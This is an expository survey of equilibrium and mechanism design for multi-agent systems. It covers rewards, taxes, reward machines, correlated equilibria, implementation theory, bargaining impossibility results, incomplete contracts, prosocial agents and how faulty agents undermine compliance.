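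*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, illustrates the idea with two robots on a grid of three squares by two. Each robot shuttles between two opposite corners. A move costs 1 and each arrival at the next corner earns 3. The shortest trip takes two moves, through either of the two middle squares, and earns a net average of 1/2 per move. The robots risk a collision if they use the same middle square at the same time, but not if they use different ones. Both patterns are equilibria because neither robot can find a shorter route.

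The designer adds 1 to the first robot's payoff each time it completes a trip through one middle square, and does the same for the second robot with the other square. Each robot then averages 1 per move on its own route and less on any other, so they take different routes in every equilibrium. Rewarding only one robot would not be enough, since the other would still be indifferent between the two squares.

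A small reward is enough here because the robots were indifferent to begin with. In the joint project, an agent loses 3 by complying alone, so a reward of 1 would leave the bad equilibrium in place. The budget also understates the total reward, because it includes each reward only once, when the designer announces it, while the robots collect theirs on every trip for as long as the system runs.

Gutierrez and colleagues find equilibria by working out how severely the agents could punish one another. A sequence of states is an equilibrium outcome if no agent can gain by breaking away from it at any step, assuming that all the others then do everything they can to hold down its payoff. A program can therefore solve the some-equilibrium problem as follows:

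1. Guess a way of dividing up the budget.
2. Calculate how low the other agents could hold each agent's payoff from each state.
3. Delete every step at which an agent would do better by breaking away, even after that punishment.
4. Search what is left for a path that satisfies the objective and gives each agent at least as much as breaking away would.

Most of the work is in finding the right guess. With two agents, ten states and a budget of 4, there are 10,626 ways to spend all or part of the budget, and with a budget of 10 there are about 30 million.

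The equilibrium the program finds may rest on empty threats, since the punishers need not benefit from punishing. Allowing such threats also makes the every-equilibrium target stricter than necessary, because the designer must remove even bad equilibria that only empty threats sustain.

For objectives in linear temporal logic, the some-equilibrium and every-equilibrium problems are both PSPACE-complete. Gutierrez and colleagues also consider a simpler kind of objective, called GR(1), which has the form "if these things keep happening, then those things keep happening". An example is "if both agents keep asking for the printer, both keep getting it". For GR(1) objectives, the some-equilibrium problem is NP-complete, and the every-equilibrium problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

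### Incentives that depend on history

In that model, each agent's reward depends only on the current state. In later work, the designer can also take into account how the agents reached that state. Hyland and colleagues study agents that put their goals before their costs, and compare fixed taxes with taxes that depend on what has happened so far.

In this model, taxes cannot create equilibria that would not exist if every action were free, because an agent that can achieve its goal by switching strategies will do so whatever the tax. A designer who needs at least one equilibrium to be good therefore only has to check whether the game without costs has a good equilibrium, which is a 2EXPTIME-complete problem. If it does, a tax that makes all actions equally expensive preserves that equilibrium.

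For the every-equilibrium target, the designer must also tax away each bad equilibrium. Hyland and colleagues prove that this is possible for a finite set of them under two conditions:

- In each bad equilibrium, some agent has an alternative that does not cost it its goal and that the designer can tell apart by watching the agents' actions.
- No chain of such alternatives leads a single agent back to where it started, because no tax can make an agent prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

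They also prove that taxes with memory can succeed where every fixed tax fails. In their example, the agents can achieve their goal without entering a forbidden state, but a few visits do them no harm. A fixed tax doesn't deter those visits because the agents care about their average cost over an endless run. A single tax of 1,000 averages 0.001 per step over a million steps, and the average approaches zero as the run continues. A tax with memory can charge every agent more at every step after the first visit, which raises their average cost.

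Real agents are less patient than this, so a fixed fine affects them more than the model suggests. The permanent tax also has a drawback, since a single accident would penalise all the agents permanently. *Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that history-dependent incentives are more powerful when agents can achieve their goals to different degrees.

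*Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) applies the idea to rewards. A reward machine is a program that tracks the agents' route through the states and gives them rewards based on it. In the paper's example, a robot can carry goods from a loading point to a destination through a left corridor or a right one, which is under maintenance. A delivery is worth 2 to the designer, and using the left corridor is worth another 1. The robot is indifferent between all routes, so in the worst equilibrium for the designer, it moves back and forth between the loading point and the right corridor, and the designer gets 0.

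If the reward were for reaching the destination, the robot would receive it whichever corridor it used. A reward machine can instead give a reward of 1 only when the robot arrives from the left. Each three-step round trip then gives the designer 3 − 1 = 2, or 2/3 per step. Rewarding only every second delivery raises this to 5/6 per step, and rewarding only every kth delivery gives 1 − 1/(3k). The designer can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so there is no best machine.

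This result again depends on the robot's indifference. If the delivery route cost the robot 0.1 per step more than wandering, a payment of 1 for every tenth delivery, about 0.03 per step, would be too small to make it deliver.

Najib and Perelli measure success by the designer's payoff in either the best equilibrium, the optimistic view of how agents will choose, or the worst, the pessimistic view. They report that a program can solve both versions to any desired precision in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. Their argument works for the best equilibrium, but for the worst, the printed procedure searches for the lowest payoff across all reward machines as well as all equilibria. Since one of those machines gives no reward, the result cannot exceed the original worst payoff, and the procedure would wrongly answer "no" for the delivery robot. Their proof that the pessimistic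 version is NP-hard does not depend on this procedure.

| Designer's tool | Some equilibrium | Every equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching actions off (Perelli) | 2EXPTIME-complete | At most triply exponential time |
| Fixed rewards, general objective (Gutierrez and colleagues) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed rewards, GR(1) objective (Gutierrez and colleagues) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
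| Taxes (Hyland and colleagues) | 2EXPTIME-complete | At least as hard; no upper limit known |
| Reward machines (Najib and Perelli) | coNP-hard; polynomial time with an NP solver | NP-hard |

The rows differ mostly because the agents have different kinds of goals. The 2EXPTIME results are for agents with temporal-logic goals, and the easier results are for agents that maximise an average payoff. A designer therefore has a much better chance of computing an answer if the agents can be described by numerical payoffs and the objective can be written in GR(1) form. Requiring the objective to hold in every equilibrium sometimes makes the problem harder, but with fixed rewards and a general objective the problem stays in the same complexity class.

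Gutierrez and colleagues also assume that the designer knows the game completely. If the designer's model leaves out a robot's reason to prefer one middle square, a guarantee about every equilibrium of the model may not hold for the real system.

### Advice from a shared signal

Instead of changing the payoffs, a designer can give the agents something to coordinate on. Take two vehicles that meet at a narrow bridge:

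| | Agent 2 gives way | Agent 2 goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Agent 1 goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one vehicle goes and the other gives way. In a third, each vehicle gives way with probability 2/3 and gets an average payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. In that equilibrium, both vehicles go one time in nine, and each gets 0.

Now suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes other than 0, 0, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each agent its own part. An agent should follow this advice if it expects the other to do so:

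- An agent told to go knows that the device told the other to give way. It gets 7 by going and 6 by giving way.
- An agent told to give way knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction. It gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average by giving way and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by going.

Following the advice is therefore a best response in both cases. Each agent gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average, which is more than in the symmetric equilibrium without the device, and they never collide. If the device chose 6, 6 half the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time, the average would rise to 5.25, the most any such device can achieve here. An agent told to give way would then be indifferent between following the advice and ignoring it.

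The advice has to be private. If an agent learned that the device had told both agents to give way, that agent would go instead and get 7 rather than 6.

Robert Aumann introduced this arrangement, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but not the other way round, so a trusted signal widens the range of outcomes that a designer can secure without fines or rewards. It also makes the calculation easier, because the requirement that no agent gain by disobeying any piece of advice is a set of linear inequalities. For a game written out as a table, a program can therefore find the best correlated equilibrium by linear programming in polynomial time.

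However, a signal does not remove any of the old equilibria. If agent 1 always goes and agent 2 always gives way, whatever the device advises, neither gains by starting to follow the advice. The device therefore meets the some-equilibrium target but not the every-equilibrium one. Similarly, in the joint project, it is still an equilibrium for both agents to ignore the rules even when the device advises them to comply.

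Aumann (1987) argued in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that rational agents will end up in a correlated equilibrium even without a designer if they share a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. In the joint project, this would limit how often the agents miscoordinate, because both would have to comply together at least three times as often as agent 1 complied alone. The designer still would not know which correlated equilibrium to expect, and in one of them both agents always ignore the rules.

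*Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) calls the assumption that players start with the same beliefs controversial. It is a strong assumption for agents built by different companies. If agent 1's builder assumes that 90% of agents comply and agent 2's builder assumes that 10% do, agent 1 will comply alone every time.

### Whether one good equilibrium is enough

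Designers who settle for one good equilibrium need a reason to think the agents will choose it. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) explicitly assumes that all agents "will cooperate when presented with an NE". Methods that train agents by trial and error also tend to aim for one good equilibrium. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for an equilibrium that meets an agent's requirements and treats ruling out all the alternatives as beyond the scope of such learning.

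The best argument for this position is that published rules make compliance a focal point, an outcome that stands out so clearly that everyone expects everyone else to choose it. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but drivers agree on a side because the law names one. A designer can publish the rules, recommend compliance and distribute software that complies by default. In the joint project, compliance is also the outcome both agents prefer. The every-equilibrium target may be expensive, and Eric Maskin showed that for some objectives no design can meet it.

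Hyland and colleagues are more sceptical. They describe two robots whose only goal is to avoid crashing, in an orchard whose owner wants them to pick apples. Picking apples is an equilibrium, but so are countless ways of doing nothing useful, and they say it is "by no means obvious" that the robots will choose the one the owner wants.

The joint project is a harder case than the rule of the road. A driver has no safe alternative to guessing what others will do, but an agent that ignores the project's rules is guaranteed a payoff of 3. It may understand what the rules recommend and still doubt that its partner will take the risk of following them. If the agents have ignored the rules in the past, that record is also a focal point.

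A puzzle called the electronic mail game shows that private announcements may not be enough to overcome such doubts. Suppose there is at most a 50% chance that the rules have come into force, and only agent 1 learns whether they have. Complying before they come into force is worth nothing. If they are in force, agent 1's software notifies agent 2, whose software sends a confirmation, which agent 1's software confirms in turn, and so on until a message is lost.

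If agent 2 receives no message, the rules are probably not in force, so it ignores them. If agent 1 receives no confirmation, its own message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, so it puts the chance that agent 2 will comply below one-half. It needs that chance to be three-quarters before it complies, so it ignores the rules too. The same argument applies after any number of messages, so neither agent ever complies. Few real agents would reason through hundreds of steps, but the puzzle is still a good reason to post rules where every agent can see that the others have seen them.

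Removing every bad equilibrium also falls short, because an outcome can stop being an equilibrium and still be likely. Najib and Perelli use such a case in their proof that the pessimistic problem is NP-hard. Two agents are indifferent between two bad states, and the designer offers to pay one of them in the first state and the other in the second. Whichever of these states their choices lead to, one agent wants to change its choice, so neither state is an equilibrium outcome. This holds only because the model forbids random choices. If both agents chose at random, the bad states would be an equilibrium outcome again, and the designer would be paying for it.

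A bad equilibrium is therefore a bigger concern when agents must be more confident that others will comply before they comply themselves. Publishing the rules is probably enough if the threshold is 10%, but it may well not be at 75%, and the designer should then look for a fine or a promise that removes the bad equilibrium. If neither is available, a smaller fine of 2 with certain detection would still lower the threshold in the joint project to 25%, so even an agent with no idea what its partner will do would comply.

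## Outcomes that no rule set can secure

When a designer looks for a rule set and fails to find one, either the search was too slow or there was nothing to find. The complexity results for restrictions, sanctions and rewards concern how long a search can take. A rule set that is hard to find may still turn up through a lucky guess, and the designer can then use it. If no suitable rule set exists, a faster computer can only confirm that, and the designer has to change something other than the rules. What to change depends on the obstacle:

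| Obstacle | What the designer could change |
| --- | --- |
| The agents cannot reach the objective even if they all comply. | The system or the objective |
| They can reach it, but some agent gains by breaking the rules. | The payoffs, or the agents' ability to bind themselves |
| Some agent wants something more than it minds any sanction. | The actions open to that agent |
| The right outcome depends on preferences the designer doesn't know. | The use of money, the order of moves, or the tolerance for error |
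| The rules can't distinguish situations that call for different actions. | What the rules can refer to, or the agents themselves |

### Out of reach even with full compliance

Ågotnes and colleagues separate compliance from feasibility, which is whether any rule set would secure the objective if everyone obeyed it. For example, if two agents share one printer, no rule set can let both hold it all the time.

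Rules in this model can only remove transitions between states, so some objectives are easy to identify as impossible. If the nearest charger is twelve moves away, no traffic law can let a robot reach one within ten.

Universal objectives, by contrast, still hold when a rule set is restricted further. If any rule set secures one, so does a rule set that leaves exactly one action in every state. The designer therefore only has to check rule sets of that kind, and if none of them works, the objective is infeasible. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are about a million such rule sets, out of 3.5 billion in all.

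When no rule set can secure an outcome, the designer can add to the system or aim for a weaker outcome. If two agents both want constant use of one printer, for instance, the designer can buy a second printer or settle for giving each agent repeated turns on the first.

### Reachable but unstable

The fair rule set for the shared resource is feasible, but each agent gains by breaking it if the other complies, and no other rule set secures the designer's objective. This argument assumes that the designer can only forbid actions, and that the agents choose once, choose separately and can't commit in advance. It no longer applies if the designer can impose fines or the agents deal with each other repeatedly.

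A binding contract removes the third. In the TCP example, two users could sign an agreement under which anyone who runs the defective version alone pays the other 2. A user who cheats then gets −2 instead of 0, which is worse than the −1 from complying. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests ways of sustaining cooperation among language models, includes contracts in which agents share the benefits of cooperation. It also cites Jackson and Wilkie's result that side payments do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each player commits to them unilaterally. The users therefore need an agreement that binds both of them, and someone to enforce it.

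### Goals that outweigh any sanction

Payments can stabilise any outcome if the agents are willing to trade their goals for money. *Incentive engineering for Boolean games* (Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues, 2013) studies agents that refuse this trade. It gives the example of someone whose goal is to stay alive, and who will choose to do so at any level of tax.

In a Boolean game, each agent controls some switches and has a goal, which is a logical formula that can also depend on other agents' switches. Each setting of a switch has a cost, to which the designer can add a tax. Let e be the total expense of an agent's choice, and let μ be the expense of its most expensive choice. The agent's utility is

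1 + μ − e if its goal is met, and −e if it is not.

An agent therefore gets at least 1 when its goal is met and at most 0 when it isn't. Raising the taxes doesn't close this gap, because it also raises μ.

In one example, agent 1 wants switch q to be on. Agent 2 controls both q and r, and wants at least one of them on. Turning q on costs 10 and turning r on costs nothing, so agent 2 turns on only r and agent 1 doesn't achieve its goal. A tax of 11 on turning r on makes q the cheaper choice, and both agents then achieve their goals. But no tax could make agent 2 leave both switches off.

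Taxes can also steer an agent that has no chance of meeting its goal, since all its choices then serve the goal equally badly. Wooldridge and colleagues prove that taxes can make an objective hold in some equilibrium exactly when there is an outcome with two properties:

- The objective holds.
- No agent whose goal is unmet could meet it by changing its own choice.

As in the model of Hyland and colleagues, the second property is necessary because an agent that can meet its goal by switching will do so whatever the taxes. If no agent can do this, the only reason left to switch is to save money, and the designer can remove that reason by taxing every choice except the intended one. The tax only needs to be slightly above the highest cost an agent could incur, so if taxes of that size fail, larger ones will too.

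In some games, no outcome has the second property. If one agent wants two switches to match and the other wants them to differ, one of them always has a reason to flip its own switch. No tax on these two agents produces an equilibrium, so the designer can't secure any objective, even one that is always true.

Taxing a third agent can sometimes end the chase. In one example, agents 2 and 3 chase each other in this way as long as agent 1's switch is on. If agent 1 turns it off, each of the other two can meet its goal by turning its own switch on. Agent 1 doesn't care about the others and saves 1 by leaving its switch on, but a tax of 10 on leaving it on makes agent 1 turn it off. Wooldridge and colleagues say the resulting equilibrium has all three switches off, but agent 3 would then gain by turning its switch on. The outcome with only agent 1's switch off is an equilibrium.

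Making the objective hold in every equilibrium is harder. Suppose two agents want their switches to match and the designer wants both switches on. Leaving both off is an equilibrium under any tax, because if only one agent turned its switch on, the switches would no longer match.

A designer may be unable to tell whether a particular game meets the condition for taxes to work. A program has to find an outcome and show that no dissatisfied agent has a better choice. An agent with 30 switches has about a billion choices. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP. It is only NP-complete if each goal is written as a list of alternative combinations of switch settings.

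Where taxes fail, the designer can make the unwanted action impossible or give the agent another way to reach its goal. A spending limit can also help, because a tax above the limit works as a ban. The agents in the model can pay any tax, but a program with 50 in its account can't pay 60. Software told to complete a task as cheaply as possible has the preferences that Wooldridge and colleagues describe only while it has no budget.

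### Unknown preferences and Solomon's judgment

The right outcome often depends on what the agents want. For example, a designer may want the printer to go to whichever agent needs it more urgently, but not know which one that is. Implementation theory, a branch of mechanism design, studies such problems. A state is a full description of the agents' preferences, and a social choice rule F lists the acceptable outcomes F(t) for each state t. The designer must write one game for all states. Under the strict definition in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003), the game implements F if its equilibrium outcomes in every state are exactly the acceptable ones.

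The designer in this theory may attach any outcome to any combination of messages from the agents. Somebody writing rules for an existing system has less freedom, so they can't achieve anything that is impossible for this designer. Objectives that don't depend on what the agents want, such as avoiding collisions, don't raise this problem.

Eric Maskin found a condition that every rule must satisfy if a game is to implement it in Nash equilibrium. It is now known as Maskin monotonicity:

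Suppose a is in F(t), and whenever an agent ranks a at least as high as an outcome b in state t, it also does so in state t′. Then a is in F(t′).

An acceptable outcome stays acceptable unless it falls below some other outcome in some agent's ranking. This condition is necessary because if the outcome hasn't fallen below another in any agent's ranking, no agent has a new reason to change its message. The old equilibrium therefore survives in the new state, so its outcome has to be acceptable there too.

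The biblical judgment of Solomon violates this condition. Two women, here called Anna and Bess, claim the same baby. Both know who the mother is, but Solomon doesn't, and he threatens to cut the baby in two. Each woman most wants the baby for herself. The real mother would rather give it up than see it killed, but the impostor would rather see it killed than let her rival have it.

| | If Anna is the mother | If Bess is the mother |
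| --- | --- | --- |
| **Anna's ranking, best first** | Anna gets it, Bess gets it, cut | Anna gets it, cut, Bess gets it |
| **Bess's ranking, best first** | Bess gets it, cut, Anna gets it | Bess gets it, Anna gets it, cut |
| **Acceptable outcome** | Anna gets it | Bess gets it |

Anna ranks the outcome "Anna gets it" first in both columns. Bess ranks it last when Anna is the mother and second when Bess is. Since the outcome is acceptable when Anna is the mother and falls in neither woman's ranking when Bess is, monotonicity requires it to be acceptable in the second case too, but it isn't.

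No game can solve Solomon's problem in Nash equilibrium. Suppose a game has an equilibrium in which Anna, as the mother, gets the child. This is the worst outcome for Bess, so she would switch to any message that changed it. Since she doesn't switch in equilibrium, every message she could send must leave the child with Anna. If Bess is the mother instead, she still can't change the outcome, and Anna already has what she most wants. The same messages are therefore still an equilibrium, and the impostor gets the child. Solomon's threat worked in the story only because the impostor accepted it, and one who understood the test would have protested just as the mother did.

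Monotonicity is also nearly sufficient. The main theorem of Maskin's *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999) is that a game can implement any monotonic rule if there are at least three agents and the rule satisfies "no veto power". That condition requires an outcome to be acceptable whenever all agents, or all but one, rank it first. The standard construction works roughly as follows:

1. Each agent reports the state, proposes an outcome and names a whole number.
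2. If all agents report the same state and propose the same acceptable outcome for it, that outcome happens.
3. If exactly one agent dissents, it gets its own proposal only if, in the state the others report, it would be no better off with that proposal.
4. In all other cases, the agent that named the highest number gets its proposal.

If everyone tells the truth, a lone dissenter can't gain. If everyone tells the same lie and the outcome is unacceptable, monotonicity guarantees that some agent prefers an alternative that step 3 lets it claim, so the lie is not an equilibrium. The contest in step 4 prevents equilibria with wider disagreement unless nearly everyone already has their favourite outcome, in which case "no veto power" makes that outcome acceptable. With only two agents, the designer couldn't tell which one was the dissenter.

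Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, show that a designer can do without the no-veto-power condition if the game may include random outcomes or awards, neither of which occurs in equilibrium. They still assume that the agents know one another's preferences and act on their incentives. Kfir Eliaz found that a stronger form of monotonicity is needed when some agents are faulty.

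### Honest reporting as a dominant strategy

A designer might prefer a rule under which each agent does best by reporting its preferences honestly, whatever the others report. The agents then don't need to know or guess anything about one another. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is almost never possible without restrictions on the agents' preferences. Their theorem has four premises:

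- The rule picks a single outcome for every combination of rankings.
- At least three different outcomes can result.
- Each agent might have any strict ranking of the outcomes.
- Reporting its true ranking is a dominant strategy for every agent.

Any such rule is dictatorial: one particular agent always gets its favourite among the possible outcomes.

Suppose three agents choose among four rule sets, W, X, Y and Z, by a points system proposed by the eighteenth-century mathematician Borda. Each agent gives 4 points to its first choice, 3 to its second, and so on. Agent 1 ranks them X, Y, Z, W, and the other two rank them Y, X, Z, W. If all three report honestly, Y beats X by 11 points to 10. If agent 1 instead reports X, Z, W, Y, then X beats Y by 10 points to 9. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) recall in *Implementation Theory* that Borda meant the system only for "honest men".

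Requiring only Nash equilibrium doesn't help if the rule must pick a single outcome in each state. Maskin and Sjostrom report that a monotonic single-outcome rule must also be dictatorial if every strict ranking is possible and at least three outcomes are each acceptable in some state. A rule that accepts several outcomes in a state can avoid dictatorship. For example, with three or more agents, some game implements the rule that rejects an outcome only when all agents prefer the same alternative to it.

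The designer can also avoid the impossibility result by assuming that agents don't hold certain preferences. Suppose the agents are choosing a speed limit, and each prefers limits closer to its own ideal. If they report ideals of 30, 50 and 80, the designer can choose the middle one. The agent that wants 80 gains nothing by reporting 200, since the middle value stays at 50, and reporting less than 50 would only lower the limit. With only two options, majority voting also gives agents no reason to misreport.

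### One buyer and one seller

Money is another way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If agents value outcomes in money, VCG payments make honest reporting a dominant strategy. But the payments generally don't sum to zero, so an outside party has to supply or absorb the difference.

Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the problem remains for a single trade even if honesty only has to be a best response on average. Suppose agent 1 holds a resource that agent 2 wants to buy. Each knows only its own value for the resource, the two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. The theorem, which *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* applies to bargains such as those behind energy-saving work in buildings, is that no design can meet all of these conditions:

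- Honesty is a best response if the other agent is honest, given what each believes about the other's value.
- They trade whenever the buyer values the resource more than the seller does.
- The buyer pays exactly what the seller receives.
- Neither agent expects to lose by taking part.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

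1. The agents should trade when v exceeds c, which happens half the time. The average gain from those trades is 1/3, so the average gain per encounter is 1/6.
2. A buyer with value v trades with probability v, since that is the chance that c is lower. If its value were slightly higher, by d, it could still report v and would gain about d × v more. To keep it honest, its expected payoff must therefore rise with its value at a rate of v. Starting from at least 0, that makes at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.
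3. By the same reasoning, a seller with value c must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6.
4. The agents together need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6.

An outsider would have to contribute 1/6 per encounter on average. The VCG payments require exactly this subsidy, because the buyer pays c and the seller receives v. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8 and the outsider supplies the other 0.5.

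Without a subsidy, the best design lets the agents trade only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 above the seller's. This captures 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. One way to achieve this is to have both agents name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, buyers understate their values and sellers overstate theirs by just enough to produce the 1/4 gap.

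### Money, stages and near misses

Money also makes Solomon's problem solvable. Suppose that getting the child, compared with seeing it go to the other woman, is worth 100 to the mother and 20 to the impostor. Solomon knows these two figures but not who is who. He can proceed in two stages:

1. He asks Anna whether the child is hers. If she says no, Bess gets it.
2. If Anna says yes, Bess can concede, and Anna gets the child. Or Bess can object, in which case Bess gets the child and pays 50, while Anna pays 1.

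If Anna is the mother, Bess won't pay 50 for something worth 20 to her, so she concedes. If Bess is the mother, she would object, so Anna says no to avoid paying 1. The mother gets the child in both cases, and nobody pays.

This works only if agents ignore empty threats. If Bess is the impostor, she could threaten to object anyway, and if Anna believed her, Anna would give up the child. Those strategies form a Nash equilibrium, although Bess would lose 30 by carrying out the threat. Solomon therefore needs a stricter equilibrium concept that rules out such threats. With such a concept, designers can implement many rules that violate monotonicity.

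Maskin and Sjostrom warn that some of these designs rely on threats to do something bad for everyone, such as destroying useful goods. The threats fail if the agents can agree on something better when it is time to carry them out. This kind of renegotiation is a particular problem with two agents. In economic settings with three or more, the general positive results still seem to hold.

A designer can also accept a small chance of the wrong outcome. Suppose Solomon is willing to use a lottery that gives the child to the mother with 99% probability and to the other woman with 1%. When Anna is the mother, she prefers this lottery to one that keeps her 99% chance but replaces the other woman's 1% with a 1% chance that the child is cut in two. When Anna is the impostor, she prefers the second lottery. The first lottery therefore falls in her ranking when the state changes, so monotonicity no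 longer requires it to be acceptable in both states. According to Serrano, designers can approximately implement essentially every rule in this way if it depends only on how agents rank outcomes. This excludes a rule that maximises the sum of utilities, because it also depends on how strongly agents feel.

Approximation doesn't help the buyer and seller, because they don't know each other's values. When preferences are private even among the agents, honest reporting must still be an equilibrium, and that condition causes the 16% loss.

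Wu and colleagues' auction for choosing social laws is truthful despite these theorems because it addresses a narrower problem. They assume that every forbidden action costs a given agent the same amount, so each agent's private information is a single number. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's premise that agents may rank the outcomes in any order therefore doesn't hold. The designer also pays the agents out of its own funds, so payments among them don't have to balance.

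The auction maximises the designer's expected profit, so it may not choose the social law that is best overall. Suppose forbidding one action is worth 1 to the designer and costs the agent an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent accepts an offer of r with probability r, leaving the designer a profit of 1 − r, so the designer does best by offering 1/2. The agent refuses half the time, even though the restriction is always worth more to the designer than it costs the agent. A most profitable law always exists, because the number of possible laws is finite and the designer can choose to forbid nothing, but finding it is as hard as any problem that a program can solve in polynomial time with an NP solver.

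### Situations the rules cannot distinguish

Even a designer who knows what the agents want can't write a rule for every situation that might arise. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) uses the economic theory of incomplete contracts to argue that rules are therefore insufficient and that developers must build agents that care about others.

Huang and colleagues model a designer whose language sorts the possible situations into groups, and whose rules can depend on the group but not on the situation within it. They call a group "incontractible" if no single combination of actions gives the highest total payoff in all of its situations.

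Their theorem needs a stronger assumption, called strict incontractibility. Whatever mechanism the designer chooses, there must be a positive probability of a situation, within some group, in which no combination with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium for self-interested agents. The conclusion is that even the best equilibrium falls short of the highest total payoff on average, by at least

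p_min × γ,

where p_min is the probability of the least likely situation and γ is the smallest loss from any combination that isn't the best.

The theorem adds little to its assumption that no best combination is an equilibrium, since it follows immediately that the best equilibrium is not a best combination. When the assumption holds matters more, and an incontractible group does not guarantee it. Suppose two robots should both turn left in one situation and both turn right in another, but the rules can't distinguish the situations. A rule that rewards the robots for turning the same way makes both outcomes equilibria. Robots that can see which situation they are in can then both turn the correct way, so the theorem's measure of loss, which considers only the best equilibrium, is zero.

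Huang and colleagues prove the assumption for two cases in which every agent always gains by defecting. In one, an agent can defect without changing any record the designer can verify. In the other, the gain from defecting exceeds the largest reward or penalty available. Fines fail to deter defection in the same two cases.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't apply if the rules can cover everything, or if the designer can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. They therefore write that "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate the loss, or "no common mechanism" in the abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* listed for the ICML 2026 conference. Ng and Shen (2026) leave out the qualifier in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, where they report the theorem as showing that "no mechanism" can close the gap under incomplete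 contracts.

An older objection comes from Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued in 1999 that parties who can foresee their possible payoffs don't need to describe every situation in advance. If they can commit not to renegotiate, they can agree on a game whose equilibrium reveals the relevant payoffs later. Critics doubt that agents can make that commitment or do the necessary calculations.

### Whether agents have to care about one another

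Huang and colleagues test their theory on games in which agents can cooperate or defect, and put in high or low effort. A contract can see whether they cooperate but not how hard they work. With one choice of numbers in their payoff formula, a contract that rules out defection leaves this game:

| | Agent 2 works hard | Agent 2 slacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 works hard** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
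| **Agent 1 slacks** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

The total is highest, at 20, when both agents work hard, but either agent would then gain 2 by slacking. In the contract's two best equilibria, one agent works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 19, or 95% of the maximum. In a third equilibrium, each agent works hard with probability 1/3 and gets 8 on average.

Huang and colleagues define a prosocial agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff. If its partner works hard, an agent gains 2 by slacking but reduces the total by 1, so an agent with λ above 2 works hard. It also works hard if its partner slacks, because that raises both its own payoff and the total. Two such agents reach a total of 20, which no contract of this kind could achieve with selfish agents.

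Huang and colleagues prove more generally that if λ is high enough, a best combination is an equilibrium in every situation. This requires a condition on ties, and the agents must recognise which combination is best even where the rules can't distinguish the situations. The argument for prosocial agents is strongest where they can do so, for instance if a robot can see that an aisle is blocked in a way nobody foresaw.

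Better monitoring of effort would solve the problem in the example even if the agents weren't prosocial, and repeated dealings or asking each agent about the other's work might too. Prosocial agents can still get stuck in a bad equilibrium. In the joint project, where two agents get 4 each if both comply and 3 each if both ignore the rules, an agent that complied alone would reduce the total from 6 to 3. Two agents that cared only about the total could therefore go on ignoring the rules. Huang and colleagues exclude such cases by defining a social dilemma as a situation in which cooperating always raises the total.

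Their claim that prosociality also benefits each agent needs qualifying. The proof considers the case without a contract, where prosocial agents all cooperate and selfish agents all defect. If the contract in the example has led agent 1 to slack while agent 2 works hard, making both prosocial reduces agent 1's payoff from 12 to 10.

Agent builders have a similar incentive problem. If the other agent is prosocial, a builder gets 12 from a selfish agent and 10 from a prosocial one. If the other agent is selfish and will slack against a prosocial partner, a builder gets 7 from a prosocial agent and an average of 8 from a selfish one, provided the two selfish agents settle into the random equilibrium. Each builder therefore does better with a selfish agent in both cases, although both would prefer 10 each to 8 each. A firm that builds all the agents can avoid this problem, but in an open system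 builders need a reason to make their agents prosocial.

Huang and colleagues recognise that even one selfish agent can exploit the rest, and suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code before cooperating. If such checks were reliable, a rule could refer to prosociality directly, and the designer could exclude agents that lacked it.

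## Best responses when some agents are faulty or irrational

A rule set is self-enforcing if complying is each agent's best response when all the others comply. In a large or open system, some agent will eventually crash, contain a bug or pursue a goal that nobody anticipated. The remaining agents then have to decide whether complying is still worthwhile, so a few faulty agents can change how all the others behave.

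### How few faults are enough

Suppose ten agents work on a joint project with the same payoffs as in the two-agent version. An agent that complies gets 4 if all the others comply and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the rules gets 3 whatever the others do. Each agent intends to comply but fails with probability ε, independently of the others.

The other nine all comply with probability (1 − ε)^9, so complying is a best response when

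4(1 − ε)^9 ≥ 3, or ε ≤ 1 − (3/4)^(1/9) ≈ 3.1%.

With a hundred agents, the exponent is 99 and the limit falls to about 0.29%. Above the limit, agents that work perfectly stop complying, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

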